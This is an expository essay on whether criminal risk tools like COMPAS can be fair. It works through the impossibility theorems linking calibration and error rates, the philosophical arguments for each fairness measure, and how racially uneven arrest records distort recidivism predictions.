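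ProPublica answered the argument from base rates by pointing out that COMPAS flagged 59% of Black defendants, although 51% reoffended, and 35% of white defendants, although 39% reoffended. Accurate scores can produce this pattern, even though it looks like overestimating one group's risk and underestimating the other's. Suppose everyone in one group has a 55% risk of reoffending, everyone in another has a 45% risk, and the tool scores them all correctly. A court that flags everyone above 50% will flag all of the first group and none of the second.

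The gap in false positive rates still has consequences for the people flagged, and these were Chouldechova's main concern. If courts punish everyone who is flagged more harshly, the average difference in punishment between Black and white non-reoffenders is the extra penalty multiplied by that gap. If each flag added 30 days in jail, Black non-reoffenders in Broward would serve an average of 13.5 extra days and white non-reoffenders 7. Where a flag brings treatment or support, the same gap could favour the group with more flags.

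The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's. Which view fairness requires is a moral question that the formula can't settle. But the formula does show that when base rates differ, an imperfect tool with equal positive predictive values must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates or both, so it can't satisfy both views. Chouldechova found that COMPAS lacked error rate balance at every threshold.

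### The theorem for risk scores

Chouldechova's formula applies to a flag at a single threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves, which they treat as probabilities between 0 and 1. They set three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups*: in each group, 30% of the people who score 0.3 reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
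- *Balance for the negative class*: the average score of non-reoffenders is the same in both groups.
- *Balance for the positive class*: the average score of reoffenders is the same in both groups.

The two balance conditions extend error rate balance from flags to scores. The theorem is that all three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. If base rates are equal, a tool could meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as their score. Those scores would not distinguish people by their risk, but more informative scores may also meet the conditions. If prediction is perfect, every reoffender can score 1 and everyone else 0.

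The proof starts from a consequence of calibration. If 100 people score 0.3, their scores add up to 30, and 30 of them reoffend. Across a whole group, then, the scores must add up to the number of reoffenders. Let *x* be the average score of non-reoffenders and *y* the average score of reoffenders. For a group with base rate *p*,

(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*

The balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups, so one pair of values must satisfy both groups' equations. For group A, with a base rate of 50%, the equation reduces to *x* + *y* = 1. For group B, with a base rate of 40%, it is 0.6*x* + 0.4*y* = 0.4. The lines for these equations cross only at *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect prediction. For example, if reoffenders average 0.6 in both groups, non-reoffenders must average 0.4 in group A and 0.267 in group B. If the base rates are equal, both equations give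 the same line, and any point on it satisfies both.

The theorem can apply to COMPAS even though COMPAS gives deciles rather than probabilities. An analyst can replace each decile with the share of people at that score who reoffended. If that share is the same for both races, the result is a calibrated score and the theorem applies to it. The theorem applies equally to a judge's estimates of risk, because the proof does not depend on where the scores come from. Replacing COMPAS with human judgement would therefore leave the conflict in place and make it harder to measure.

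### What later work relaxes

The simplest way to resolve the conflict is to give up one of the measures. Penn and Patty credit Hardt, Price and Srebro with showing in 2016 that a court can equalise the error rates of any existing score across groups by randomly changing some of the resulting decisions, as long as calibration is not required. Other work keeps all the measures but relaxes each one, or changes the setting in which they have to hold.

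**Approximate fairness.** Courts don't need the measures to match exactly, but Kleinberg and colleagues proved that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that the departures from calibration and balance, suitably weighted, must add up to at least the gap in base rates multiplied by the score's average error. This error is the score's average distance from the outcome, counting reoffending as 1 and not reoffending as 0. For groups A and B, with base rates 0.1 apart and an average error of 0.4, the minimum is 0.04, or four percentage points. With Broward's gap of 12 points and the same average error, it would be about five. Actual departures can be much larger, as in the example above, where the non-reoffenders' average scores differ by 13 points.

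Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, replaced the minimum with an exact total. Their identity covers any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, even if it is not calibrated within each group. The score's miscalibration within groups and its imbalance between groups, each given a set weight, always add up to its mean squared error multiplied by the difference between one group's share of reoffenders and its share of non-reoffenders. They call this sum the "total unfairness budget".

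The identity shows that a low score meant a higher risk of reoffending in group A than in group B, which the table for the two groups leaves out. The flag can be treated as a score of 0.60 for each flagged person and 0.33 for everyone else, the rates at which the two sets reoffended. The mean squared error is then 0.229. Group A supplies 55.6% of the reoffenders and 45.5% of the non-reoffenders, a difference of 0.101, so the budget is 0.023. Only about a fifth of the budget comes from the unequal false positive rates. The rest comes from the people without a flag, of whom 40% reoffended in group A and 26.7% in group B. The equal positive predictive values hid this difference. COMPAS's low band shows a smaller difference, with reoffending rates of 35% and 29%.

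A more accurate score has a smaller budget. This fits an earlier finding by Bell and colleagues, which Elzayn and Goldin discuss, that allowing small violations can make it possible to satisfy several fairness measures at once, and that better models make this easier. However, the budget is a net figure, so unfairness in one direction can cancel unfairness in the other without anyone being treated better. The standard fairness corrections that Elzayn and Goldin applied to the COMPAS data tended to reduce one kind of unfairness by increasing another, and total unfairness grew as accuracy fell.

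Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, asked for calibration in the score and equal error rates in the decisions based on it. In a hypothetical example, a judge sees only the score and jails everyone above 0.45. In group A, 500 people score 0.60, of whom 300 reoffend, and 500 score 0.40, of whom 200 reoffend. In group B, 480 people score 0.50, of whom 240 reoffend, and 520 score 0.31, of whom 160 reoffend. Each score matches the reoffending rate of the people who receive it, to two decimal places, and the judge applies the same threshold to everybody. The false positive and false negative rates are both 40% in each group.

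This does not contradict the theorem, since the average scores of non-reoffenders still differ, at 0.48 in group A and 0.38 in group B. Chouldechova's formula also still applies, because 60% of the people jailed in group A would have reoffended, compared with only 50% in group B. The arrangement also jails 80 more people in group B who would not have reoffended than the original flags did, and no more who would have. Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge that equal error rates generally mean departing from the most accurate decisions.

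**Outcomes other than yes or no.** The theorem assumes that people either reoffend or do not. Elzayn and Goldin constructed a case in which the outcome can be any number from 0 to 1, and the tool can determine only whether it will fall in the upper or lower half. The tool predicts 0.75 for the upper half and 0.25 for the lower. If the groups' outcomes differ only in the share of people in each half, the predictions are calibrated within each group, and people with the same outcome get the same prediction in both groups, even though the groups' average outcomes differ. The case shows that the theorem has a limit, but it does not give courts a way to satisfy both measures, because the tool in the example never puts anyone in the wrong half and recidivism tools are far less accurate.

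All these results take the base rates as given. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) instead assume that people decide how to act based on how the system will classify them and the consequences. In their method, the authorities first equalise the error rates by randomly adjusting some classifications, then change the penalty attached to a flag until both groups offend at the same rate. Once the base rates are equal, the groups can have both equal error rates and equal positive predictive values.

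Suppose that the tool flags 60% of offenders and 40% of non-offenders in both groups, and that a flag brings a $1,000 fine. Offending raises a person's chance of being fined by 20 percentage points, so its expected cost is $200. Suppose also that one group would offend as rarely as the other only if its expected cost were $300. To equalize the offending rates, the fine for that group must be $1,500. Two flagged people then pay different fines because they belong to different groups. Penn and Patty acknowledge this and compare it to fines that rise with income. They also show that equal penalties can satisfy both measures in some circumstances, but not in general.

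The model fits tax audits or compliance checks better than bail decisions. In the model, people choose how to behave before the system classifies them, whereas a defendant gets a COMPAS score before the conduct the score is meant to predict.

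## Which statistical measure fairness requires

If fairness requires both calibration and equal error rates, every imperfect tool is unfair to somebody whenever base rates differ between groups. Some philosophers avoid this conclusion by arguing that fairness requires only one of the two, or neither.

### The case for equal error rates

Loi and Heitz (2022) point out in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that ProPublica gave no clear argument that the gap between Black and white defendants' false positive rates was discriminatory. The implied argument is that people who would not reoffend all have the same claim to be left alone. They can lose their freedom if they are mistakenly flagged, so a tool that makes this mistake more often in one group puts more of the burden of crime control on members of that group who would not reoffend.

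The philosopher Sune Holm gave this idea a firmer basis in John Broome's principle that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When there are too few kidneys for patients with equal claims, a hospital can still be fair by giving each patient an equal chance of getting one. Non-reoffenders have equal claims to release, and on Holm's view equal false positive rates give them equal chances of it. Castro and Loi set out and criticise this argument in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*.

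Castro and Loi reject the last step. A false positive rate is a ratio for a whole group, and individual members' chances of a mistaken flag can be quite different from it. Most tools give the same score for the same facts, so a defendant's chance of a mistaken flag is in effect either 0 or 1. Equalising the rates between two groups changes how many people in each group are mistakenly flagged, but it does not equalise individuals' chances.

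Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues more cautiously that if the ratio of false positives to false negatives differs between groups, that is a reason to suspect unfairness. The difference does not in itself make a tool unfair. In Broward County, COMPAS's false positive rate was 1.6 times its false negative rate for Black defendants and half its false negative rate for white defendants. A court that cared less about jailing innocent people when they were Black could produce the same pattern.

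### Long's argument from thresholds

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that fairness depends on where a court sets its risk threshold for detention, not on false positive rates. Suppose a needless detention does 3 units of harm, releasing someone who reoffends does 2, and correct decisions do none. Detention then does less expected harm than release when the risk of reoffending is above 3/(3 + 2), or 60%. If the harms are the same for every defendant, a court that weighs everyone's interests equally will use a 60% threshold for everyone.

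To equalise false positive rates, Broward County would have to detain some white defendants while releasing Black defendants with the same chance of rearrest. Long adds that equalising these rates would hurt Black defendants if a high score brought a benefit. If the county gave cash to high-risk people, for example, Black defendants would need a higher score than white defendants to get it.

Long accepts that different thresholds can be fair when the harms differ, and says there are many reasons to think detention is worse for Black defendants and their communities. But this argument for different thresholds depends on how much harm detention does, and would apply even if base rates were equal.

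Long tests the intuition behind equal error rates with the example of a teacher who grades papers from two sections of a course. In each section, 80% of the B grades are correct and the rest should have been As.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given by mistake | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers that get a B | 10% | 40% |

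Filbert, a student in section 2 who deserved an A and got a B, complains that being in that section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about unfairness to his section. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, lays out the reasoning:

1. A higher false positive rate in a person's group gives that person no reason to prefer being in the other group.
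2. If an inequality gives nobody such a reason, nobody can complain of procedural unfairness because of it.
3. If nobody can make that complaint, the inequality is not enough to make the procedure unfair.

The first premise holds only if the teacher would have given Filbert's paper the same grade in section 1. In that case, the A papers in section 2 must have looked weaker, on average, than those in section 1. But a teacher prejudiced against section 2 could produce the same table, and Filbert would then have good reason to want to switch sections. Since both teachers would have the same error rates, the example supports Hellman's view that error rates are grounds for suspicion but not proof.

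COMPAS does not use race, so changing only a defendant's race would not change the score. A critic could object that a Black defendant who had been white all along would probably also have had better schooling and a safer neighbourhood, and so a lower score. Lippert-Rasmussen suggests that Long could reply that this objection concerns social justice, not the procedure. This reply defends Long's argument, but it also means that a tool can pass Long's test even if social injustice affects the scores it gives courts.

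### Coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) tests eleven proposed measures on a case without race or crime. Each person gets a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. To predict whose coin will land heads, the predictor uses the number on each person's label as their score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

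Suppose room A ends up with 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.125, while room B has 10 with coins labeled 0.6 and 10 with coins labeled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
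| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share of tails predictions that are correct | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share of people predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1.0 |

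The ten proposed measures in the rows all differ between the rooms. Only the eleventh, calibration within groups, holds. Yet the predictor does not use the rooms, relies on the one relevant fact about each person, and is as accurate as any predictor could be. Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair, so fairness cannot require any of the ten measures to be equal across groups. They differ because most coins in room A are strongly biased, while all those in room B are close to even. The example also weakens the inference from unequal error ratios to unequal concern, since applying one threshold to everybody produces the ratios of 3 and 1.

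Hedden acknowledges that race is unlike a room, because it is a basis of historical oppression and affects the facts that a tool uses. But Hedden claims only that the ten measures are not necessary for fairness, and one counterexample is enough to show that. Hedden also extends the argument to real behaviour. If someone sorted people with recidivism scores into two rooms at random, the error rates might differ between the rooms without the tool being unfair to either. With thousands of people, however, random sorting would almost never produce a gap as large as Broward County's. A large gap between races needs some other explanation, which critics can still argue involves injustice. Hedden allows that such gaps may be evidence of unfairness, which is close to Hellman's position.

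*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises an objection that Hertweck and three colleagues made to Hedden's argument. Someone can learn a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times, but no court can do this with a defendant, so recidivism tools have to infer one person's risk from what other people did. Hertweck accepts Hedden's logic but says that it does not cover such tools, for which equal error rates might still be necessary.

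The objection rests on a real difference. A coin's label of 0.6 describes that particular coin, whereas a risk score of 0.6 means at best that 60% of the people with that score reoffended. Whether a court may hold such statistics against an individual is a separate question. The objection limits Hedden's argument, but it gives no reason to require equal error rates, because it does not explain why learning from other people's records would make unequal rates unfair.

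Another objection is that the coin predictions seem fair only because nothing depends on them. Hedden answers that even if the predictions carried payoffs, nobody would be treated worse because of their room. Hedden also distinguishes the fairness of a prediction from the fairness of what people do with it. A congestion charge may be hard on poorer drivers, but a city can keep the charge and cut their income tax. Similarly, a court could keep the scores and change its thresholds, and a government could address the conditions that lead to reoffending.

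This distinction does more to defend the tool than to help the defendant. ProPublica's false positive rates depend on a threshold, which is already a step from prediction towards the decision that puts someone in jail. Hedden recognises that the better remedies may be politically impossible and that the companies selling tools cannot impose them. In some such cases, Hedden says, there is good reason to modify or abandon a tool even though its predictions are fair.

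### Whether a calibrated score means the same for everyone

The coin example does not rule out calibration as a requirement of fairness, but it does not establish it as one either. The usual argument for requiring calibration is that a score should mean the same thing whoever receives it. Long imagines a tool on which a score of 8 goes with an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants and a 60% chance for Black defendants. A judge who does not know this detains everyone with an 8. Each Black defendant with that score then has a 40% chance of being detained needlessly, compared with 20% for each white defendant. The effect is the same as deliberately setting a lower threshold for Black defendants.

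Even supporters of calibration do not think it is enough. Stewart (2022), in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*, notes that a tool can be calibrated within groups by giving everyone their group's base rate as a score. An innocent person from a group with a high base rate would then get a higher score than a reoffender from a group with a low one.

A deeper problem is that everybody belongs to many groups. Stewart gives an example with seven people. One, a white man, scores 0 and does not reoffend. The other six each score 2/3, and the table shows how many of them reoffend.

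| People who score 2/3 | Black | White | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Women | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Total | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 4 of 6 |

The score is calibrated by race, since two-thirds of the Black people and two-thirds of the white people who receive it reoffend. It is also calibrated by sex. An audit that checked race and sex separately would therefore miss that the score overestimates the risk of Black men and white women and underestimates the risk of Black women and white men.

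Courts have made a similar mistake. Stewart recalls *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, in which five Black women challenged layoffs based on seniority. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a recession. The court would consider race or sex discrimination but not a combination of the two, and it saw no sex discrimination because the company had hired women before 1964.

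Checking calibration for every combination of race and sex would solve the problem in the table, and a score that passes is also calibrated by race and by sex. But age, disability and religion may matter too, and each extra trait leaves fewer people in each combination to check. Stewart proves that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for every possible group. For example, a group might contain only one person, with a score of 0.3. That person either reoffends or does not, so the group's reoffending rate is 1 or 0, not 0.3. Similarly, error rates are equal for every possible grouping only if all reoffenders get one score and all non-reoffenders get one score.

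*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) uses the overlap between groups to attack the "same meaning" argument. In one example, Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8. Among people with that score, the predicted outcome occurs for 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women and 70% of 20-year-old white women. The tool is calibrated by race and by age, but this does not settle which of these figures is Emily's risk. Philosophers of probability call this the *reference class problem* and have no agreed solution to it.

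Hu argues that if supporters of calibration do not know which group is the right one for each person, calibration by race cannot guarantee that a score means the same thing for two people. If they have a method for finding the right group, they can look up each person's risk directly and do not need the guarantee. Supporters could instead claim that scores mean the same on average for each race, but Hu thinks this is little comfort to someone whose score is wrong.

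Hu's argument refutes the claim that a calibrated score means the same for everyone, but there is still a more modest reason to check calibration. If a tool overstates Black defendants' risk by 20 points on average, a court that knows this and does nothing is accepting an error it could correct. Hu does not rule out other justifications for calibration, including using it to find other kinds of unfairness.

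### Cases where miscalibration looks fair

Loi and Heitz argue that whether fairness requires calibration depends on how people use the score. They adopt Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of discrimination, which is roughly treating people worse because they belong to a socially important group, through a type of act that leaves members of the group worse off.

In the first case, Ann and Bob choose films using a service's estimate of how likely they are to enjoy each one. Watching a film they like is worth 1, watching one they dislike is worth -1, and skipping it is worth 0, so they should watch any film they have more than a 50% chance of enjoying. The estimates are accurate for women but not for men. If the service gives Bob an estimate of 60% when the true figure is 40%, he watches the film and loses 0.2 on average. Men end up worse off because of the inaccurate estimates, so the service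 discriminates against them.

In the second case, a judge deciding on parole uses different thresholds for men and women to equalise their error rates. A high-risk label then implies a different chance of reoffending for each sex. Loi and Heitz count only one harm, needless imprisonment, which falls on the same share of male and female non-reoffenders. They conclude that neither sex is worse off and that the judge does not discriminate.

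This conclusion depends on averaging the harm over non-reoffenders only. If two groups of 1,000 people contain 500 and 600 non-reoffenders, and the false positive rate is 40% in both, the judge needlessly imprisons 200 people from the first group and 240 from the second. Averaged over all members, the harm is greater in the second group. Loi and Heitz acknowledge that other ways of measuring harm might lead to other fairness requirements. Their parole case therefore shows that miscalibration can be fair if one already accepts the way of counting harm that favours equal error rates.

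Lippert-Rasmussen challenges calibration with a hiring example. Past sexism has kept women from gaining experience, so 180 of 500 male applicants are qualified for a job but only 20 of 500 female applicants are. The hiring committee judges each application correctly 90% of the time, whatever the applicant's sex.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Judged qualified | 194 | 66 |
| Judged qualified and really qualified | 162 (84%) | 18 (27%) |
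| Unqualified but judged qualified | 32 of 320 (10%) | 48 of 480 (10%) |
| Qualified but judged unqualified | 18 of 180 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |

The committee's error rates are equal for men and women, but its favourable verdicts are much less reliable for women. Researchers usually test for bias in hiring by sending out identical applications under male and female names, and this committee would pass that test. Lippert-Rasmussen suggests that most people would agree it is unbiased. If miscalibration is not unfair here, and hiring does not differ from sentencing in any relevant way, then miscalibration is not automatically unfair in sentencing either. Lippert-Rasmussen considers several possible differences, such as that punishment harms people while a job benefits them, and finds none convincing.

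Long's argument can also be turned against calibration. Suppose that, among applicants judged qualified, a larger share of the women than of the men are unqualified. By Long's premises, an unqualified man has no complaint about this, because he has no reason to wish he were a woman. If he had been a woman with the same application, his chance of being wrongly judged qualified would still have been 10%. Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that miscalibration is unfair unless it reflects a difference in base rates, but does not recommend that American judges adjust scores by race.

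Hedden could accept part of this, because the committee gives only a yes or no, and the coin example already shows that positive predictive values need not be equal. The disagreement is sharper if the committee gives marks, and men with a given mark succeed more often than women with the same mark. Calibrating those marks would mean taking an applicant's sex into account. In a similar case Hedden discusses, the coins have no labels, but every coin in one room has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in the other has a 30% chance. Only a predictor that uses the room can be calibrated. Hedden would rather give up the rule against using group membership than calibration. In hiring, that would mean treating being male as evidence of being qualified, which many people would call discrimination.

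### Where the debate stands

Hu's survey of the debate finds that few of the proposed measures may be necessary for fairness and none is sufficient. Calibration still has the strongest claim to being necessary, though some disagree. David Gray Grant argued in 2023 that fairness requires equal error rates. Benjamin Eva rejected calibration in 2022 and proposed instead that differences between groups' average scores should match the differences in their base rates.

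Hu discusses Eva's example of a tool that puts a driver's accident risk at 5% with good credit and 10% with bad credit. The true risk for young drivers is 3.75% regardless of credit, while for old drivers it is 2.5% with good credit and 5% with bad. With equal numbers in each category, both age groups have the same average score and the same average risk, so Eva sees no unfairness to either. Hu objects that an old driver with good credit gets the same score as a riskier young driver and gains nothing from the tool's leniency towards old drivers with bad credit.

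Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of fairness. Eva is concerned with fairness to groups, Hedden with unfairness to individuals because of their group, Long with procedures, and Loi and Heitz with discrimination. A tool could be fair in one of these senses but not in another.

The arguments against requiring equal false positive rates are stronger than those for it, so ProPublica's figures do not by themselves prove that COMPAS is unfair. Northpointe's defence is incomplete, because scores that predict equally well for Black and white defendants can still be wrong for Black women or young white men. Both sides also measure the tool against rearrest, and a score calibrated to predict rearrest may not be calibrated to predict whether people reoffend.

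## Arrest as a stand-in for crime

Recidivism tools learn from records of arrests, convictions and returns to prison, because nobody has a record of who actually committed crimes. Most crimes never lead to an arrest. Americans reported only about two in five violent victimisations to the police in 2019, according to survey figures cited in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021). In 2017, arrests cleared 45.6% of the violent offences and 17.6% of the property offences known to police, according to FBI figures. Multiplying the two rates for violent crime gives a rough estimate that fewer than one in five leads to an arrest, though the rates cover different years and slightly different offences. Police also sometimes arrest the wrong person, so some records link people to crimes they did not commit.

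Comparisons of estimated risk between groups are misleading when police catch a larger share of offenders in some groups than in others. If the share were the same in every group, crimes that don't lead to arrest would make everyone's estimated risk too low by the same factor, and the comparisons would still be valid.

### Equal offending, unequal arrests

Suppose courts in an invented town assess 1,000 people from the east side and 1,000 from the west side, and 40% of each group reoffend. Police patrol the east side more heavily, and they catch 75% of the reoffenders there and 50% on the west side. Half of each group is more likely to reoffend than the other half, and a good tool can distinguish the two halves.

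| | East side | West side |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
| Rearrested | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Riskier half: reoffend | 300 of 500 (60%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
| Riskier half: rearrested | 225 of 500 (45%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| Safer half: reoffend | 100 of 500 (20%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| Safer half: rearrested | 75 of 500 (15%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |

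A tool trained to predict arrests from data that includes where people live will score the riskier east-siders at 0.45 and the riskier west-siders at 0.30. A court with a threshold of 0.40 would then jail 500 people from the east side and nobody from the west side, although the riskier halves of the two sides are equally likely to reoffend. An auditor who compared the scores with arrests would find perfect calibration within groups, and more arrest data wouldn't change that result.

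Now suppose the tool has no data on where people live. It gives everyone in the two riskier halves a score of 0.375, so it treats equally risky people alike. The same auditor would report that it understates the risk of east-siders, 45% of whom are rearrested, and overstates the risk of west-siders. Correcting this apparent bias would bring back the unfair scores, and Fogliato and colleagues warn that developers who adjust a tool using only rearrest data may do this.

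The COMPAS data are ambiguous in the same way. Within each risk band, Black defendants were rearrested at higher rates than white defendants. This could mean that the scores were lenient towards Black defendants, or that both groups offended equally often and police caught more of the Black offenders.

Uneven policing also affects the criminal records that tools use as inputs. In the invented town, an east-sider with three past arrests has probably committed about four offences, and a west-sider with three has probably committed about six. If both keep offending at their past rates, police will arrest each of them about three more times. Their records predict rearrest equally well, but the west-sider commits 50% more crimes.

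Giving a tool more information can make this problem worse. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) examines the effect of telling a tool that already uses past arrests whether a person lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Past arrests are only a rough guide to future ones, so the added information improves the prediction of arrests, and the tool gives higher scores to people from heavily policed neighbourhoods. But among people with the same record, those from heavily policed neighbourhoods have probably committed fewer offences. If where people live has little effect on how they behave, adding the neighbourhood therefore makes the tool worse at predicting crime.

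Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved a general condition under which a tool trained on arrests will generally predict offending better if it leaves out a given fact about a person. The condition holds when, among people who are alike on everything else the tool uses, the fact goes with more arrests but less offending, or the reverse. The simple version of the rule assumes that the tool's estimate rises or falls in a straight line with the fact. Developers can check the link with arrests in their data, but they usually have to guess the link with offending. When the team applied the idea to 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county, it had to simulate who reoffended, and the case for including location depended on the simulation's assumptions.

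### Evidence by type of offence

Drug arrests overstate how often Black Americans commit drug offences compared with white Americans. Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, but police have arrested Black people for it much more often, according to a 2013 report by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Survey answers about drug use are not fully reliable, but misreporting would have to differ greatly by race to explain this gap. Research in Seattle, cited by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, used surveys and observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. Because police concentrated on certain areas, they arrested Black people who delivered drugs at a higher rate than white people who did. Drug deals have no victim who calls the police, so officers mostly find them where they look, and the arrests can then lead to more patrols in the same places.

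Violent crimes usually have a victim, who can often describe the attacker. Fogliato and colleagues used such reports to compare offenders with arrests in about 3.5 million incidents from 16 states between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white.

| Share of reported offences that led to arrest | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
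| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Here the gap is reversed. Black offenders committed 76% of the reported robberies, but by these figures they would make up about 63% of the people arrested for them. A tool trained on these arrests could understate Black defendants' risk of committing another robbery.

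Much of the difference comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, where 89% of the reported simple assault offenders were Black, police made an arrest in 26% of cases. In and around Nashville, where 57% were Black, they made an arrest in 54%. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a white one, so its low arrest rate pulls down the statewide figure for Black offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that such patterns may arise because police put less effort into crimes against Black victims or because residents who distrust the police cooperate less, but their data cannot separate these explanations. When they tried to isolate the effect of race with regression, its size and direction changed depending on which crimes they included.

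National victim surveys are more reassuring, because the racial mix of attackers that victims describe roughly matches that of people arrested for violent crimes. This may be compatible with the 16-state figures. Black victims are more likely to report crimes to the police, and most violence is between people of the same race, so police files may contain a larger share of Black offenders' crimes. A lower arrest rate for those crimes could then make the racial mix of arrests match that of attackers. Even if that is right, errors that cancel out nationally can still distort the scores of people in Memphis or Nashville.

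Arrest rates differ between offences as well as between races. In Fogliato and colleagues' analysis that included incidents with several victims or offenders, police made arrests in 24% of reported rapes and 50% of reported aggravated assaults. Suppose a rapist and a man convicted of aggravated assault each have a 20% chance of repeating their crime. If every crime were reported, their chances of rearrest at those rates would be about 5% and 10%, so a tool trained on arrests would rate the rapist's risk as half the other man's.

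A tool that predicts any rearrest combines drug and other minor offences with violent ones. Police probably arrest Black offenders more readily for the minor offences, but may arrest them less readily for the violent ones. The net effect on the tool's predictions is mostly unknown. Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, reviewed the large literature on race and arrest and found that few researchers had tried to measure how much these differences in arrest bias the tools.

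### Mayson's argument

The legal scholar Sandra Mayson argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that the problem lies in prediction itself, because all prediction assumes that the future will resemble the past. If one racial group has more recorded arrests, any competent forecast from those records will rate that group as riskier. Designers can exchange one kind of disparity for another, but they cannot remove all disparity.

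Mayson then separates two reasons why the recorded rates might differ. One is distortion, as when police arrest Black people more often for something white people do just as much. The remedy is to predict something else, or to stop predicting if no better record exists. The other is a real difference in offending, which Mayson attributes to segregation and poverty rather than any innate tendency. No change to the tool can remove that difference, and hiding it could leave more crimes undetected in the communities that suffer them. Mayson accepts that it may be impossible to tell how much of a given disparity each one causes.

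Mayson therefore concludes that scrapping the tools would not solve the problem. Judges deciding without them also look at criminal records, so they carry the same inequality forward and may add prejudices of their own that are harder to detect.

As a public defender in New Orleans, Mayson learned that three past arrests suggested serious trouble for a white man but meant little for a Black man, because police arrested Black men all the time for trivial things. A tool that ignores race would treat the two records as equal, but a judge who knew the city might not. Human judgement therefore need not repeat every distortion in the records, though whether judges do allow for the difference is an empirical question. Mayson would prefer to have the tool allow for it by taking race into account. That could make the scores more accurate and, on average, lower for Black defendants, but it also raises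 legal problems.

### The defence from violent arrests

Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, tried to avoid distortion by testing the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) against arrests for violence, where police have less discretion. Federal probation officers use the PCRA to decide how closely to supervise people and what help to offer them. Its 15 items cover criminal history, work and education, social ties, substance abuse and attitudes, and add up to a maximum of 18 points. The researchers matched each Black offender with a white offender of similar age, the same sex and the same type of offence, and followed the resulting 33,074 people for at least a year.

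Police rearrested 9% of the Black offenders and 6% of the white offenders for violence. The PCRA ranked offenders well within both groups, with an AUC of 0.72 for Black offenders and 0.75 for white offenders. A given score also corresponded to nearly the same rate of violent rearrest in each group. In the moderate band, for example, 16% of Black offenders and 14% of white offenders had a violent rearrest. Black offenders scored 1.1 points higher on average, and criminal history accounted for two-thirds of that gap.

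Skeem and Lowenkamp reject the suggestion that biased records merely predict biased arrests, and give three reasons. Criminal history predicts violent arrest about equally well for both races. The other items, such as work and substance abuse, improve the prediction even after criminal history is taken into account. Similar tools also predict the offences that people admit to in surveys.

The first reason is weak, because in the invented town past arrests predict future arrests equally well on both sides even though the west-sider commits more crimes. The second is somewhat stronger, but unemployment might also bring a person into more contact with the police. The third is the strongest, because survey answers do not depend on who gets caught. It shows that the tools pick up real behaviour, but not that Black and white people with the same score offend at the same rate. The results of Fogliato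 and colleagues also suggest that violent arrests are racially skewed, possibly in the opposite direction from drug arrests.

### Changing what the tools count

Predicting only violent arrests still has a clear advantage, because it excludes drug possession, public disorder and other offences where arrests depend most on where police patrol and whom they stop. It does not correct for the differences between cities and between types of violence, or for violence that victims never report. Violent rearrest is also rare, which makes it hard to predict. Mayson reports that Pennsylvania's sentencing commission decided it could not forecast violence well enough to give judges the scores.

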